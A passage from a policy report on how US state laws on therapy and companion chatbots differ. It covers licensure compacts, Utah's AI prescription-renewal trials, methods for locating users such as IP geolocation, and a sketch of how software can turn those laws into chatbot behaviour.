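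Suppose a therapist licensed only in Massachusetts has a client who studies in Boston and goes home to New York for the summer. The therapist can get a New York licence, pause the treatment until September or look for an exception. Some states let an out-of-state clinician practise for a limited number of days a year, or continue treating an existing patient who is travelling. Since 2019, Florida has let clinicians licensed elsewhere register to treat people there online without a full Florida licence. The exceptions vary by state and profession, so the therapist has to check them before the client leaves.

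This system depends on therapists remembering to ask clients where they are and on clients telling the truth. Boards don't observe sessions and usually learn of a problem only when someone complains, so nobody knows how often clinicians treat people in states where the clinicians aren't licensed. If a client lied, a record of having asked at least gives the therapist evidence of good faith.

### Faster licences and authority to cross borders

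States have made it easier for licensed professionals to practise across state borders through agreements called licensure compacts. Some compacts speed up the process of getting a licence in another state, while others let clinicians work there without a separate licence.

The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact helps doctors get licensed in several states faster. A doctor applies through their main state of practice, which checks their training and disciplinary record once and certifies the result to the other states. Each state the doctor chooses then issues its own licence, with its own fee and renewal date. Doctors still need a licence from every state where they have patients, and they answer to each state's medical board.

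PSYPACT, the compact for psychologists, goes further by letting a psychologist licensed in their home state get a single authorisation to treat clients online in every member state. The Counseling Compact also relies on the home-state licence, but counsellors must get a "privilege to practise" for each additional state.

| Compact | What the clinician receives | Membership around the end of 2025 |
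|---|---|---|
| Interstate Medical Licensure Compact | A separate full licence from each chosen state | More than 40 states |
| PSYPACT | One authorisation for online practice in all member states | About 40 states |
| Counseling Compact | A privilege to practise in each chosen state | Nearly 40 states, most not yet issuing privileges |

California and New York belonged to none of the three at that time.

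The compacts reduce the number of permissions a clinician needs, but not the number of state laws the clinician must follow. A psychologist working through PSYPACT must follow the law of the client's state, including its rules on when to warn someone a client has threatened, and that state can withdraw the psychologist's authority to practice there. A Utah psychologist who treats a client in Colorado would presumably also have to follow Colorado's limits on using AI in therapy.

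This makes compacts a poor model for most chatbot laws. Companion chatbot laws do not require an operator to get permission before entering a state, and an agreement like PSYPACT would leave in place duties such as Washington's hourly reminders for minors. A compact could help more with the therapy bans, which keep certain products out of a state altogether, but only if the states with bans agreed to let those products in.

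Compacts are also slow to take effect. States began joining the medical compact in 2015, and it issued its first licences in 2017. The Counseling Compact's sponsors finished its text in 2020, but counselors could not get privileges under it until autumn 2025, starting with Arizona and Minnesota.

### What the pandemic waivers changed

In spring 2020, as clinics closed, nearly every state relaxed its licensing rules for out-of-state clinicians. Some states accepted any valid licence from another state, while others required clinicians to register or allowed them to treat only existing patients. Most of these waivers ended between 2021 and 2023.

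In a 2022 *JAMA Health Forum* study, Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues measured how much Medicare patients used this freedom. Among about 8.4 million patients who had a telemedicine visit in the first half of 2021, 5% had at least one with a clinician in another state. People living near a state border accounted for 57% of the out-of-state visits. In 63% of the out-of-state visits, the patient had already seen the same clinician in person since March 2019.

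The waivers therefore seem to have mainly helped people keep a clinician they already had, often one just across the border. Most patients did not use them to look for care nationwide. But the study covers people on Medicare, most of whom are over 65, and Medicare did not pay counsellors directly until 2024. The study offers little evidence about younger people in talk therapy, who might have used the waivers differently.

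The end of a waiver could disrupt care suddenly. In 2021 Johns Hopkins Medicine, in Baltimore, had to tell more than 1,000 patients in Virginia that their telehealth appointments could not go ahead. Many could presumably travel to Baltimore or find another doctor, so this figure is not a count of patients who went without care.

Blocking a chatbot at a state border can cause similar disruption. A person who has used an anxiety app every evening for months may lose it on a work trip to Chicago, when they are away from friends. Neither Illinois's ban nor Nevada's includes a grace period for visitors like the exceptions some states give clinicians. Continuity only helps if the care is worth continuing, though, and these states passed their bans because they doubted that it was.

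### Where the comparison with clinicians fails

A compact works because states largely agree on what a clinician's credential means. Psychologists across the country complete similar training and take the same national exam, so Utah can trust Colorado's decision to license one. No state examines chatbots this way, so other states have no credential to recognise.

A credential would also have to specify which version of the product it covers. A psychologist is still the same person months after passing an examination, but a chatbot's operator may have switched models and rewritten the system prompt, and either change could alter how the chatbot responds to someone in crisis. Operators would delay safety fixes if every change required a new examination, but if no change did, a licence could soon apply to a product that nobody had examined.

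Suspending a therapist interrupts the care of perhaps 30 people, while suspending a chatbot could suddenly cut off a million users, some of them in distress. A regulator might therefore hesitate to suspend even an unsafe chatbot. A fault in a chatbot can also affect all its users at once, whereas one therapist's mistakes are mostly independent of another's. But an operator can correct a fault for every user within a day, and no licensing board can correct all its therapists that quickly.

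Scale also changes the problem of knowing where a user is. A therapist can notice an unfamiliar room behind a client, ask about it and plan for the next trip. An app can reliably ask every user where they are, but if 1% of a million users answer wrongly, it will apply the wrong state's rules to 10,000 people. It needs other evidence, such as the device's IP address.

A therapist who isn't licensed in the client's state usually has to stop the session, but a chatbot's operator can limit what it does in that state instead. For example, the chatbot could pause a course of anxiety exercises for a user in Illinois and still help them find a therapist there.

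### Utah's trials of AI that prescribes

Utah is trying to find out when AI can safely do work that normally requires a licence. Its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree to suspend particular state rules for a company during a supervised trial, known as a regulatory sandbox, if the agencies that enforce those rules also agree.

#### Doctronic and the limits of a state waiver

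The first clinical trial began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), patients confirm that they are in Utah, enter the medicine they want and choose a pharmacy in the state. They then upload identification and a selfie and pay $4. The system must check for side effects and drug interactions, and pass complicated cases to a doctor. It may not renew controlled substances, change a dose or start a new medicine.

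Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, but the company did not receive a licence. The promise covers only these renewals, for 12 months, and only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. The AI must meet most of the duties that Utah law places on human telehealth providers, and patients keep their right to sue.

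Utah has gone further than any other state, but every prescription still goes out under a human physician's licence, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The company must also insure itself against harm from the AI or set aside money to cover it.

The agreement authorises renewals for "a Utah resident", but telehealth law depends on where the patient is. The agreement therefore covers a Utah resident on holiday in Las Vegas, but Utah cannot waive Nevada's law against unlicensed practice. Doctronic avoids this problem by verifying that the patient is physically in Utah, according to TownLift's *Utah’s new health pilot puts AI in charge of some prescription refills* (2026).

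Federal law was another possible obstacle. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

#### Legion Health and the agreement test

In March 2026 Utah made a similar agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatry company built around AI. Legion's system renews maintenance medicines such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the system must pass a patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. The office justifies the trial by citing a shortage of mental health providers that leaves up to 500,000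 Utahns without adequate access to care.

Physicians review the decisions of Legion's AI less closely as it passes each stage. A physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before it goes to a pharmacy, and the AI must match the physician's decision more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the fact, and the agreement rate must be above 99%, which allows at most nine. After that, physicians check only a monthly random sample.

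A review of this size can detect common errors but not rare ones. Suppose each renewal independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous mistake. The chance that none appears in the first 250 is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. For all 1,250 reviewed requests, it is about 29%. An agreement rate also counts a trivial disagreement the same as a dangerous one, and a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it.

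Utah considers more than the rate. After about three months of the Doctronic trial, an update to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later presentation to the medical board, reported that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

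This method would be harder to apply to a therapy chatbot, because two good therapists might respond very differently to the same message, while a renewal has a yes-or-no answer that a doctor can check. None of Utah's trials lets AI conduct talk therapy, but the state's mental health chatbot law already permits it without a trial if the operator follows the law's rules.

#### The medical board's objection

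On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because a doctor must consider whether the dose is still right and the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

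The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The department noted that the board's role is advisory and complained that members had prepared their letter outside a public meeting.

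The reply addresses the board's concern about immediate danger better than its concern about what comes later. The agreement is meant to test whether physicians can stop checking each renewal, so the current checks do not show that removing them will be safe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The American College of Physicians (2026) had written to the board on June 25, urging it to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

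The board has since gained more influence. It set up a working group that reviews proposals with the AI office. The office also tightened Doctronic's terms. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance, whereas previously 250 in total were enough.

Utah has continued to expand the programme, adding three trials in October 2026 for refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). At first, two physicians must independently approve every acne prescription. Vaidya writes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) that the trials could eventually lead to care plans and medicines without human review.

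### Proposals to license AI

A trial agreement covers one company for a limited time, so some legislators want a permanent credential. In 2026 Idaho and Iowa considered bills that would have created a licence for AI medical providers. The bills were based on a model from the Cicero Institute, a think tank. Manatt Health reports that each bill proposed a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice and several grades of licence, depending on what the AI did and how independently it worked. A company would have started with a two-year provisional licence, treating patients under state supervision while the board compared its results with safety benchmarks.

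Under the bills, one state could also accept another's licence through reciprocity, which would give states in a compact a licence to recognise. But both legislatures adjourned for the year without passing the bills.

Utah's office has presented a similar idea to its medical board as one of several long-term possibilities. Under it, the Food and Drug Administration would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency" like a new doctor's supervised years, and the licensing division would keep enforcing its standards afterwards.

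Supporters of a licence can argue that it would let a proven product enter the market and give patients someone to hold responsible. Experts quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer want AI prescribing to meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors, but do not oppose it. However, tests designed for people may not reveal the faults of software. An examiner can assume that a graduate who answers hard questions well will also notice an obvious emergency, but a chatbot might answer the same questions well and still miss the emergency. Its examination would therefore need many more ordinary and deliberately misleading cases.

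Utah may regulate such systems without giving them a licence. On November 24, 2026, its AI office published draft language for the 2027 legislative session. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains, the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes:

- Assistive systems draft notes or suggest diagnoses, and a licensed provider decides what to do.
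- Directive systems act before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol.
- Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

Review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates each output for the individual patient before the patient receives it. No therapist could do that for every reply in a live conversation, so a chatbot that treats depression would probably fall outside the assistive class. The company behind a system would be responsible for it as a health care provider and could face malpractice claims. The office has asked for comments and calls the text "not set in stone".

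### A sandbox shared between states

Even a successful trial in Utah gives a company no rights in Illinois. Connecticut's 2026 online safety act directs the state's economic development commissioner to plan an AI sandbox, and Manatt Health reports that the plan must assess whether states could run a reciprocal one together. With a reciprocal sandbox, companies could avoid applying separately in each state.

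A shared sandbox could follow either kind of compact. States could accept a common application and a common set of trial results, then each decide whether to suspend its own rules, just as each state in the medical compact issues its own licence. Or they could agree that a waiver from one member applies in all of them, as a PSYPACT authorisation does. The second approach would save companies more work, but each state would have to trust the others' supervision. That may be difficult, given that in the Utah dispute the state's own medical board did not trust the first trial.

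Few states could join soon. Texas has had an AI sandbox since January 2026 but had reported no public activity in it by July, and Delaware was still drafting a bill. The therapy bans in Illinois and Nevada give no one the power to suspend them for a trial, so those states would probably have to change their laws first. Connecticut's plan is not due until January 1, 2028, a year after the next group of companion chatbot laws takes effect.

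## Deciding when location matters and finding where the user is

Until states accept one another's approvals, each operator has to decide how to handle the differences between their laws. It has four options:

- apply the most demanding state's version of a duty to every user in the country (the strictest-rule approach)
- run a separate version of the chatbot for each state
- leave a state
- change what the product claims to be

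An operator can choose a different approach for each duty. Separate versions and leaving a state both require the operator to know where its users are, so it has good reason to handle as many duties as it can in the other two ways.

### Duties that can apply nationwide

States' notice requirements are easy to combine. An operator can give every US user the notice schedule that satisfies both New York and Washington, and have the chatbot confirm that it is an AI whenever someone asks. Adding a suggestion to take a break covers California's rule for minors. A user in Texas, which has no companion chatbot law, spends a few extra seconds a day reading the notices.

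Crisis protocols can be combined almost as easily. A national protocol would show the 988 number and link that Oregon requires, check for the signs of eating disorders that Washington's law covers, and use evidence-based detection methods. But an operator should be wary of adopting the strictest reading of every clause. For example, applying the strictest reading of California's rule on suicide content in every state would stop the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts with people who might be helped by the conversation.

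Lawyers give similar advice about Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that tells websites not to sell the user's data. InfoLawGroup's *Geofencers Beware* calls honouring the setting for every visitor the lowest-risk approach, because the website doesn't have to work out where visitors live and a single rule is easier to document. Staff at California's privacy agency reportedly told a state senator's office that Californians keep the right to have the setting honoured wherever they travel, so even a perfect location check would miss those who are out of state. A location check is more useful for chatbot laws, because most of them depend on where the user is rather than where they live.

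New York's limits for minors would work poorly as a national rule. An adult in Texas who refused an age check would get the children's version of the chatbot. The limits on memory also conflict with Colorado's rule on repeated signs of a crisis.

| Duty | Can one national version satisfy every state? | Main cost to users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI notices | Yes | A few extra interruptions |
| Crisis referrals | Mostly | Unneeded hotline notices |
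| Title restrictions | Yes | Very little |
| New York's limits for minors | Not without conflict | Adults who refuse an age check lose opinions and memory |
| Therapy bans | Only if the operator withdraws the service | The whole service |

The five states with therapy bans have about 19 million residents, less than 6% of the US population. An operator that applied the bans nationwide would also withdraw its therapy chatbot from the other 94%, including people in Utah, whose legislature chose to permit such products.

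### What users lose when an operator leaves or rebrands

Offering a separate version for each state restricts users the least, but the operator has to locate them, and the chatbot changes when they travel. A company can also start in a single state. In December, Constantin (2026) reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that Legion Health was planning a Utah pilot of its AI renewals for stable psychiatric patients. Starting in one state lets a company put off dealing with differing state laws, but patients elsewhere have to wait.

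Slingshot AI stopped offering Ash in Illinois in August 2025. It first told users there that the state was "currently figuring out how to set policies around services like Ash" (Rinehart, *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, 2025). The message appeared when people in Illinois tried to set up a profile, according to the Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy* (2025). Checking location only at sign-up would miss someone who signed up in Indiana and then travelled to Chicago.

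Leaving would now cut an operator off from more potential users than it did then. To avoid every therapy ban, an operator would have to leave five states. Ruder's list adds Colorado and Tennessee, which would bring the total to seven states with about 32 million residents.

Earkick stayed in Illinois and stopped using therapy terms. Dropping the terms works best under Tennessee's title restriction and is riskier under Illinois's ban, which depends on a product's purpose. Shastri reports that Earkick's chatbot nudges users to seek a therapist if their mental health worsens. A regulator could cite this sensible feature as evidence that the product still has a mental health purpose. In Nevada, new wording would not help if the system prompt still contained instructions to treat a disorder.

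Slingshot AI has also changed how it describes Ash. It once marketed Ash as the first AI designed for therapy. In a presentation on the Food and Drug Administration's website, it calls Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. On the App Store, it offers Ash for motivation, support and reflection, though it mentions that therapists helped build the app. Neither company appears to have announced a change in its Illinois policy since October 2025.

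When an operator rebrands an app, users can keep using it, but they may lose information and protection. A person with panic attacks learns less from the label "chatbot for self care" about what the designers built the product to do. And if the new wording takes the product outside Utah's legal definition of a mental health chatbot, the supplier no longer has to follow the law's rules on selling users' messages and using them for advertising.

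### Four signals of where a user is

When legal duties differ by state, the operator usually needs to know the user's current location, for the same reason a telehealth clinician does. The operator can use four main signals to infer it.

| Signal | What it measures | Accuracy at state level | Privacy cost | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP geolocation | Roughly where the user's network joins the internet | About 80% of US addresses, by one vendor's estimate | Low | Mobile networks, private relays, VPNs |
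| Device location | Where the phone or laptop is | Very high except at a border | High | Refused permission, faked coordinates |
| Billing address | Where the account holder gets bills | Depends on how many users are travelling or have moved | Medium to high | Tourists, students, free accounts |
| User's statement | Where the user claims to be | Depends on honesty and care | Low | Lies, careless answers |

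#### IP geolocation

Every device that contacts a chatbot's server reveals an internet address, because the server needs somewhere to send the reply. Internet providers hold these addresses in blocks, and a geolocation database assigns each block an estimated location. MaxMind's *Geolocation accuracy* estimates that the company's products place about 80% of US addresses in the right state and 99.8% of addresses worldwide in the right country.

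MaxMind sells these databases. IPinfo, a rival vendor, warns that companies calculate accuracy differently, so their percentages are not comparable. The 80% is also a share of addresses, not people. Many users can share one mobile address, and mobile addresses are the hardest to locate, so the share of users assigned to the wrong state could be higher than the share of addresses.

Carriers can move a mobile IP address between users hundreds of kilometres apart within minutes, as MaxMind's *IP geolocation accuracy* explains. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) compared four geolocation databases with known locations in 175 countries. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. Paying for a better database did not help much, and one vendor's commercial version had the same median mobile error as its cheaper one. Most of the mobile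 measurements came from schools in poorer countries, so errors on American networks may be smaller.

Saxon and Feamster (2021), in *GPS-Based Geolocation of Consumer IP Addresses*, used location data from American smartphones to check the accuracy of IP geolocation. In the New York region, MaxMind's free database assigned 87% of T-Mobile reports to just two points, one in New York City and one in Newark, New Jersey. It was therefore a poor guide to which side of the Hudson a user was on, which matters because New York requires companion chatbot notices and New Jersey does not. Home broadband users were much easier to locate. Around Chicago, the paid database had a median error of 3.3 km, and 90% of its estimates were within about 13 km. Errors of this size can still place a user on Chicago's south-east side in Indiana.

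In August 2025, the social network Bluesky blocked access from Mississippi because of the state's age-verification law. The block also locked out some users in other states, apparently because their mobile carriers routed traffic through Mississippi.

The databases draw partly on geofeeds, files in which network operators publish the locations of their own addresses. For *Geoflaw*, Gasser and Beverly (2026) collected these files weekly from August to November 2026. They found that about 3,800 address blocks had seriously conflicting locations in different files, and in about 1,200 cases the conflict was over the state, province or similar region. These blocks were a tiny share of the 1.6 million covered, but one file placed addresses from Washington, D.C., in Washington State. A chatbot relying on that file would give a child in D.C. the hourly reminders required by Washington State law.

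Locations also go out of date. Airbnb found that about 15% of addresses map to different coordinates on different days, according to *Proximity Features* (2026). An operator should therefore look up the address at each session rather than rely on the state stored at sign-up.

Privacy tools hide the user's IP address. Apple's Private Relay sends Safari traffic through two separate companies' servers, so that neither company knows both who the user is and which site they are visiting. Apple's *iCloud Private Relay & Privacy* explains that the website still sees an approximate region by default, but users can choose to reveal only their country and time zone. A time zone can rule out Illinois for someone in Seattle, but not for someone in Milwaukee. Private Relay mainly affects people who open a chatbot in Safari, because it does not cover most app traffic.

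A virtual private network, or VPN, sends traffic through a server that the user can often choose, so the database locates that server instead of the user. Even an accurate lookup can give the wrong legal answer. *IP Geo Workshop*, from the IAB, a body that oversees internet standards, distinguishes a user's physical location from the place where traffic leaves the network and from the legal jurisdiction.

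#### Device location

Phones calculate their position from satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts. In Saxon and Feamster's data, the phones' median estimated error was 11 to 17 metres, so device location gives the right state unless the user is almost on the border.

The operator gets this information only if the user allows it. *A deep dive into the accuracy of IP Geolocation Databases* (Callejo, Gramaglia and colleagues, 2021) examined advertising requests in Spain, France and Great Britain. It found that 18% carried GPS coordinates, 52% carried a location estimated from the IP address and 30% carried no location. People may be more or less willing to share their location with a chatbot than with apps that show advertisements. If they refuse, the operator still has the IP address, which is a weaker signal. *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple* (2026) quotes Apple's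 notice that apps may use the IP address when Location Services is off.

Exact coordinates can reveal where a user lives, or that they are at a psychiatric clinic or a domestic violence shelter. An operator doesn't need this detail to choose which state's rules to apply. It can ask the phone for an approximate location, work out the state on the device and send only the state to its servers.

#### Billing addresses and phone numbers

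A billing address shows where an account holder lived when they entered it. Banks can check it against their records, so it is harder to invent than an answer in a form. But it gives the wrong state for a tourist, or for a student whose parents pay. Free users have no billing address, and an operator that sells subscriptions through an app store may never receive one.

Phone numbers have a similar weakness because people keep them when they move. In US surveys from around 2010, roughly one in ten mobile phone owners had an out-of-state area code. Both signals also link a user's identity to mental health conversations they might prefer to have anonymously.

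#### The user's own statement

An operator can ask the user, "Which state are you in now?" This question works for travellers, requires no tracking, and lets the operator explain why the answer matters.

Careless answers matter most for states with few users. When Pew Research Center checked survey respondents who said they lived outside the United States, only 12% had used a foreign IP address, and 42% had given several nonsensical answers to open questions. Many had probably chosen that answer by mistake or without reading it. The same could happen with Vermont in a list of 50 states, because it has so few residents that even a small share of other users choosing it by mistake would outnumber the users who live there.

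Users lying about their location is a bigger problem when the truth would make them lose something they value. They gain little by lying to avoid an hourly notice, but a person in Illinois may claim to be in Indiana to keep an app that helps them sleep.

#### Travel during a conversation

A user can board a train in Milwaukee, start an anxiety exercise and enter Illinois before finishing it. A chatbot that checks location only at the start of the session would miss the change. Checking with every message would catch it but would also register false changes, because a phone's IP address can appear to jump between states while the user sits still.

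As a compromise, the software can look up the address again whenever it changes and ask the user before restricting anything. It can keep the more demanding notice schedule until the session ends. If a therapy ban applies, it can pause the exercise, explain why and keep crisis help available. Illinois has no grace period, so even a short delay carries some legal risk, but stopping abruptly could be worse for someone in distress.

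### When another company's app hides the location

An operator can lose all four signals if people reach its chatbot through another company's product. Suppose it offers a companion bot inside a messaging app. The user's phone connects to the messaging company's servers, which forward the text and perhaps an account name to the operator. The operator sees the messaging company's IP address, has no permission to use the phone's location and may have no billing record. It can ask users where they are or apply the strictest rule to everyone.

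A model developer has the same problem when its model runs inside a start-up's app. Requests come from the start-up's server, which might be in a Virginia data centre whether the user is in Chicago or Las Vegas. If the developer looked up the server's IP address, it would apply Virginia's rules to every user of the app. The start-up has to determine each user's state and either apply that state's rules in its own software or send the state to the developer with each request. The two companies can put this duty in their contract.

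Services without accounts have slightly more information for locating a user. Barnes (2025) points out in *IP Geolocation is Critical for Compliance* that their servers have little information about an anonymous user except the IP address and how long signals take to reach the device, yet the operator still has to make compliance decisions.

### What gambling sites and adult sites show

Licensed online gambling shows that companies can verify a user's state if they accept enough inconvenience. The federal Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 exempts bets placed and accepted within one state if that state's rules require age and location checks. Sportsbooks typically require access to the device's location, look for VPNs and remote-control software, and repeat the check during play. They refuse the bet if they cannot confirm the user's state.

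That default suits gambling because a refused bet does little harm. A chatbot that refused to talk until a distressed user shared their location might drive them away, and users who did share it would give up more privacy than a conversation about stress seems to justify. Gambling-style location checks make more sense for the therapy features that a state bans than for the whole chatbot.

Sweepstakes casinos, which let people play with tokens they can exchange for prizes, restrict individual features by state. According to Sweepsy's *WOW Vegas Ends SC Gameplay In Illinois; Ruby Sweeps Exits Indiana*, the Illinois Gaming Board told such companies to block Illinois residents or stop offering prizes. WOW Vegas now excludes prize-token play in 13 states. A chatbot operator could likewise remove a course of anxiety exercises in Illinois and keep its journal and therapist directory.

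Adult websites have often responded to state age-verification laws by blocking users in those states. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites a report that Pornhub was blocking 23 US states for this reason by February 2026. In a 2025 study of Google searches, David Lang and colleagues found that after states passed such laws, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. The study measured searches, not visits, so it cannot show how many people evaded a block. Still, the figures suggest people switched sites at least as readily as they disguised their location. If users of a blocked therapy app did the same, some would end up with a product whose operator ignores the law.

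Few adult sites try to stop VPN users. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 sites from places without age-check rules, and only one appeared to block both of the commercial VPNs it used. Chatbot operators could do more, but many people use VPNs for work or privacy, and blocking them all would exclude users in every state. Some lawmakers have discussed banning VPNs, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026). A more proportionate response is to treat a VPN address as an unknown location and ask the user for their state.

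### Privacy laws that limit location checks

An operator can breach a privacy law by checking a user's location to comply with a chatbot law. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, protects information that identifies a person's physical or mental health and that a company can link to them. Under the Act, an IP address can provide that link, so a message about depression stored with the sender's IP address is probably protected.

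The act also protects location data accurate to within 1,750 feet if it could reasonably indicate that someone is trying to get health services. A company may collect protected data only with consent for a specified purpose, or to the extent necessary to provide what the user asked for. An operator could argue that it cannot lawfully provide the chatbot without checking location, but collecting exact coordinates would be hard to justify as necessary when knowing the state is enough. Users can sue over violations through the state's Consumer Protection Act.

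Nevada has a similar health data law, but individuals can't sue under it. One Nevada law therefore gives a therapy app operating there a reason to find out which users are in the state, and another limits what data it may collect to do so.

Operators can design the check to reduce the conflict. MaxMind offers its data as a web service and as a downloadable database. With the database, an operator can look up IP addresses on its own servers without telling an outside company who is using a mental health app. It can then keep the state, the time and the type of signal, and delete any coordinates.

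Even a log that records only the user's state can be sensitive if it covers months, because it may show that someone travelled for an abortion or left an abusive partner. But an operator with no records cannot show a regulator which rules it applied. Keeping the log for a short time, and separately from the conversations, gives the operator some evidence with less risk to the user.

### An example with one million users

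Suppose a therapy app has one million users spread across the country in proportion to population. About 37,000 of them are in Illinois, where about 3.7% of Americans live. The operator blocks anyone whose IP address appears to be in Illinois, using a database that is right 80% of the time.

The database would place 20% of the Illinois users, or 7,400 people, in other states, so they would keep a service that Illinois forbids. If it makes about as many errors in the other direction, it would also place about 7,400 people who are in other states in Illinois, and they would lose a service that is probably lawful where they are.

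Some of MaxMind's products include a confidence score with the state they return, so an operator can treat doubtful lookups differently. As a hypothetical example, if 70% of lookups are confident and right 95% of the time, and the other 30% are uncertain and right 45% of the time, overall accuracy matches the published 80% (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80).

Under a strict default, the operator blocks everyone whose location is uncertain. It misses only about 1,300 Illinois users, because 5% of the 25,900 confident lookups are wrong. But it also blocks the 288,900 users in other states whose location is uncertain, and about 1,300 more whose confident lookups wrongly place them in Illinois.

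Alternatively, when the operator is unsure where a user is, it can ask. Suppose 90% of the users asked in Illinois answer truthfully and 1% of those asked elsewhere choose Illinois by mistake.

| Treatment of uncertain lookups | Illinois users who keep the forbidden service | Users elsewhere who lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the database | 7,400 | about 7,400 |
| Block them all | about 1,300 | about 290,000 |
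| Ask the user | about 2,400 | about 4,200 |

The strict default blocks about 6,100 more Illinois users than trusting the database does, but it also blocks about 283,000 more people elsewhere, or about 46 for each additional Illinois user. Asking users where they are blocks more Illinois users and fewer people elsewhere than trusting the database does, as long as people answer honestly. If half of the Illinois users whose location is uncertain lied to keep the app, about 6,800 would still have it, almost as many as if they weren't asked.

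A company might still choose the strict default because of the penalties. If Illinois counted each user as a violation, the maximum fine would be $74 million if the operator trusts the database and $13 million if it blocks every uncertain case. A documented effort to locate users should help reduce a fine, but the act sets no accuracy standard that an operator could meet to avoid one.

The same strict default does little harm when applied to a notice. The 290,000 people elsewhere would see a few messages that their state does not require, and an operator might accept that to reach 6,100 more people who are entitled to the notice.

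These results depend on whether the confidence scores are reliable. Nabi and colleagues found that 51% of locations fell outside the accuracy radius stated in MaxMind's free database. The radius is a different measure from the state score, but this finding is a reason for caution. Saxon and Feamster found that entries with a smaller stated radius tended to be more accurate. An operator can check the scores by comparing IP lookups with device locations for users who agree to share both, though these users may differ from those who refuse.

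## Turning a statute into behaviour the model follows

Once an operator has estimated which US state a user is in, its software has to turn that state's law into things the chatbot does or avoids. A language model can't do this alone because it tracks time poorly, its training may predate the law, and it sometimes stops following an instruction when a user resists it. A safer design divides the work among ordinary code, the model and a classifier that checks the model's replies.

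### One message through the system

Take the anxiety coach from the earlier comparison, which teaches breathing and thought exercises. On the evening of January 5, 2027, an adult in Seattle has been talking to it for three hours. She writes, "You get me better than anyone. Are you a real therapist?" The software could process her message like this:

```
function answer(message, user, session):
    state  = find_state(session.ip_address, user.stated_location)
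    age    = age_group(user)              # adult, minor or unknown
    duties = rule_table.lookup(product, state, age, local_date(state))

    if duties.block_service:
        return page(explanation, crisis_contacts, therapist_directory)

    at_risk = crisis_classifier(session.history, message)
    prompt  = base_prompt + duties.instructions
    draft   = model(prompt, session.history, message)

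    problem = output_check(draft, duties.written_rules)
    if problem:
        draft = model(prompt + problem, session.history, message)
        if output_check(draft, duties.written_rules):
            draft = prewritten_reply

    notices = notices_due(duties, session.last_notice, session.last_active)
    if at_risk:
        notices.add(crisis_contacts)

    save_log(state, rule_table.version, notices, problem)
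    return notices + draft
```

In the first two lines, the software determines that the user is an adult in Washington. It then looks up her state, age group and date in the rule table, a maintained record of which duties apply where, to whom and from when. A week earlier, the lookup would have returned no Washington duties, because the state's companion law takes effect on January 1. The software must use the user's local date, because a server set to Universal Time reaches January 1 eight hours before Seattle does. That difference is harmless if it makes a notice start early, but it can do harm if it makes a protection end early.

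Next, the software adds short instructions to the system prompt, telling the model not to claim to be human or a therapist. The model drafts a reply and a classifier checks it. If the draft includes, for example, "I've treated plenty of people like you", it fails the check, and the software gives the model the reason and has it try again. After a second failure, the user gets a reply that staff wrote in advance. Finally, the interface adds Washington's three-hour notice.

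If the same user were in Chicago, the function would stop at the block without calling the model. She would see an explanation, the 988 lifeline and a way to find a therapist.

The rule table for the coach might contain these entries:

| State | User | In force from | Duty | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Anyone | August 1, 2025 | Do not provide, advertise or offer therapy | Code blocks sign-up and exercises; staff review advertising |
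| Utah | Anyone | May 7, 2025 | Disclose AI before first access, after seven days away and on request | Code for the first two; the model for questions |
| Utah | Anyone | May 7, 2025 | Do not sell messages or use them to target advertising for other products | Data and advertising systems |
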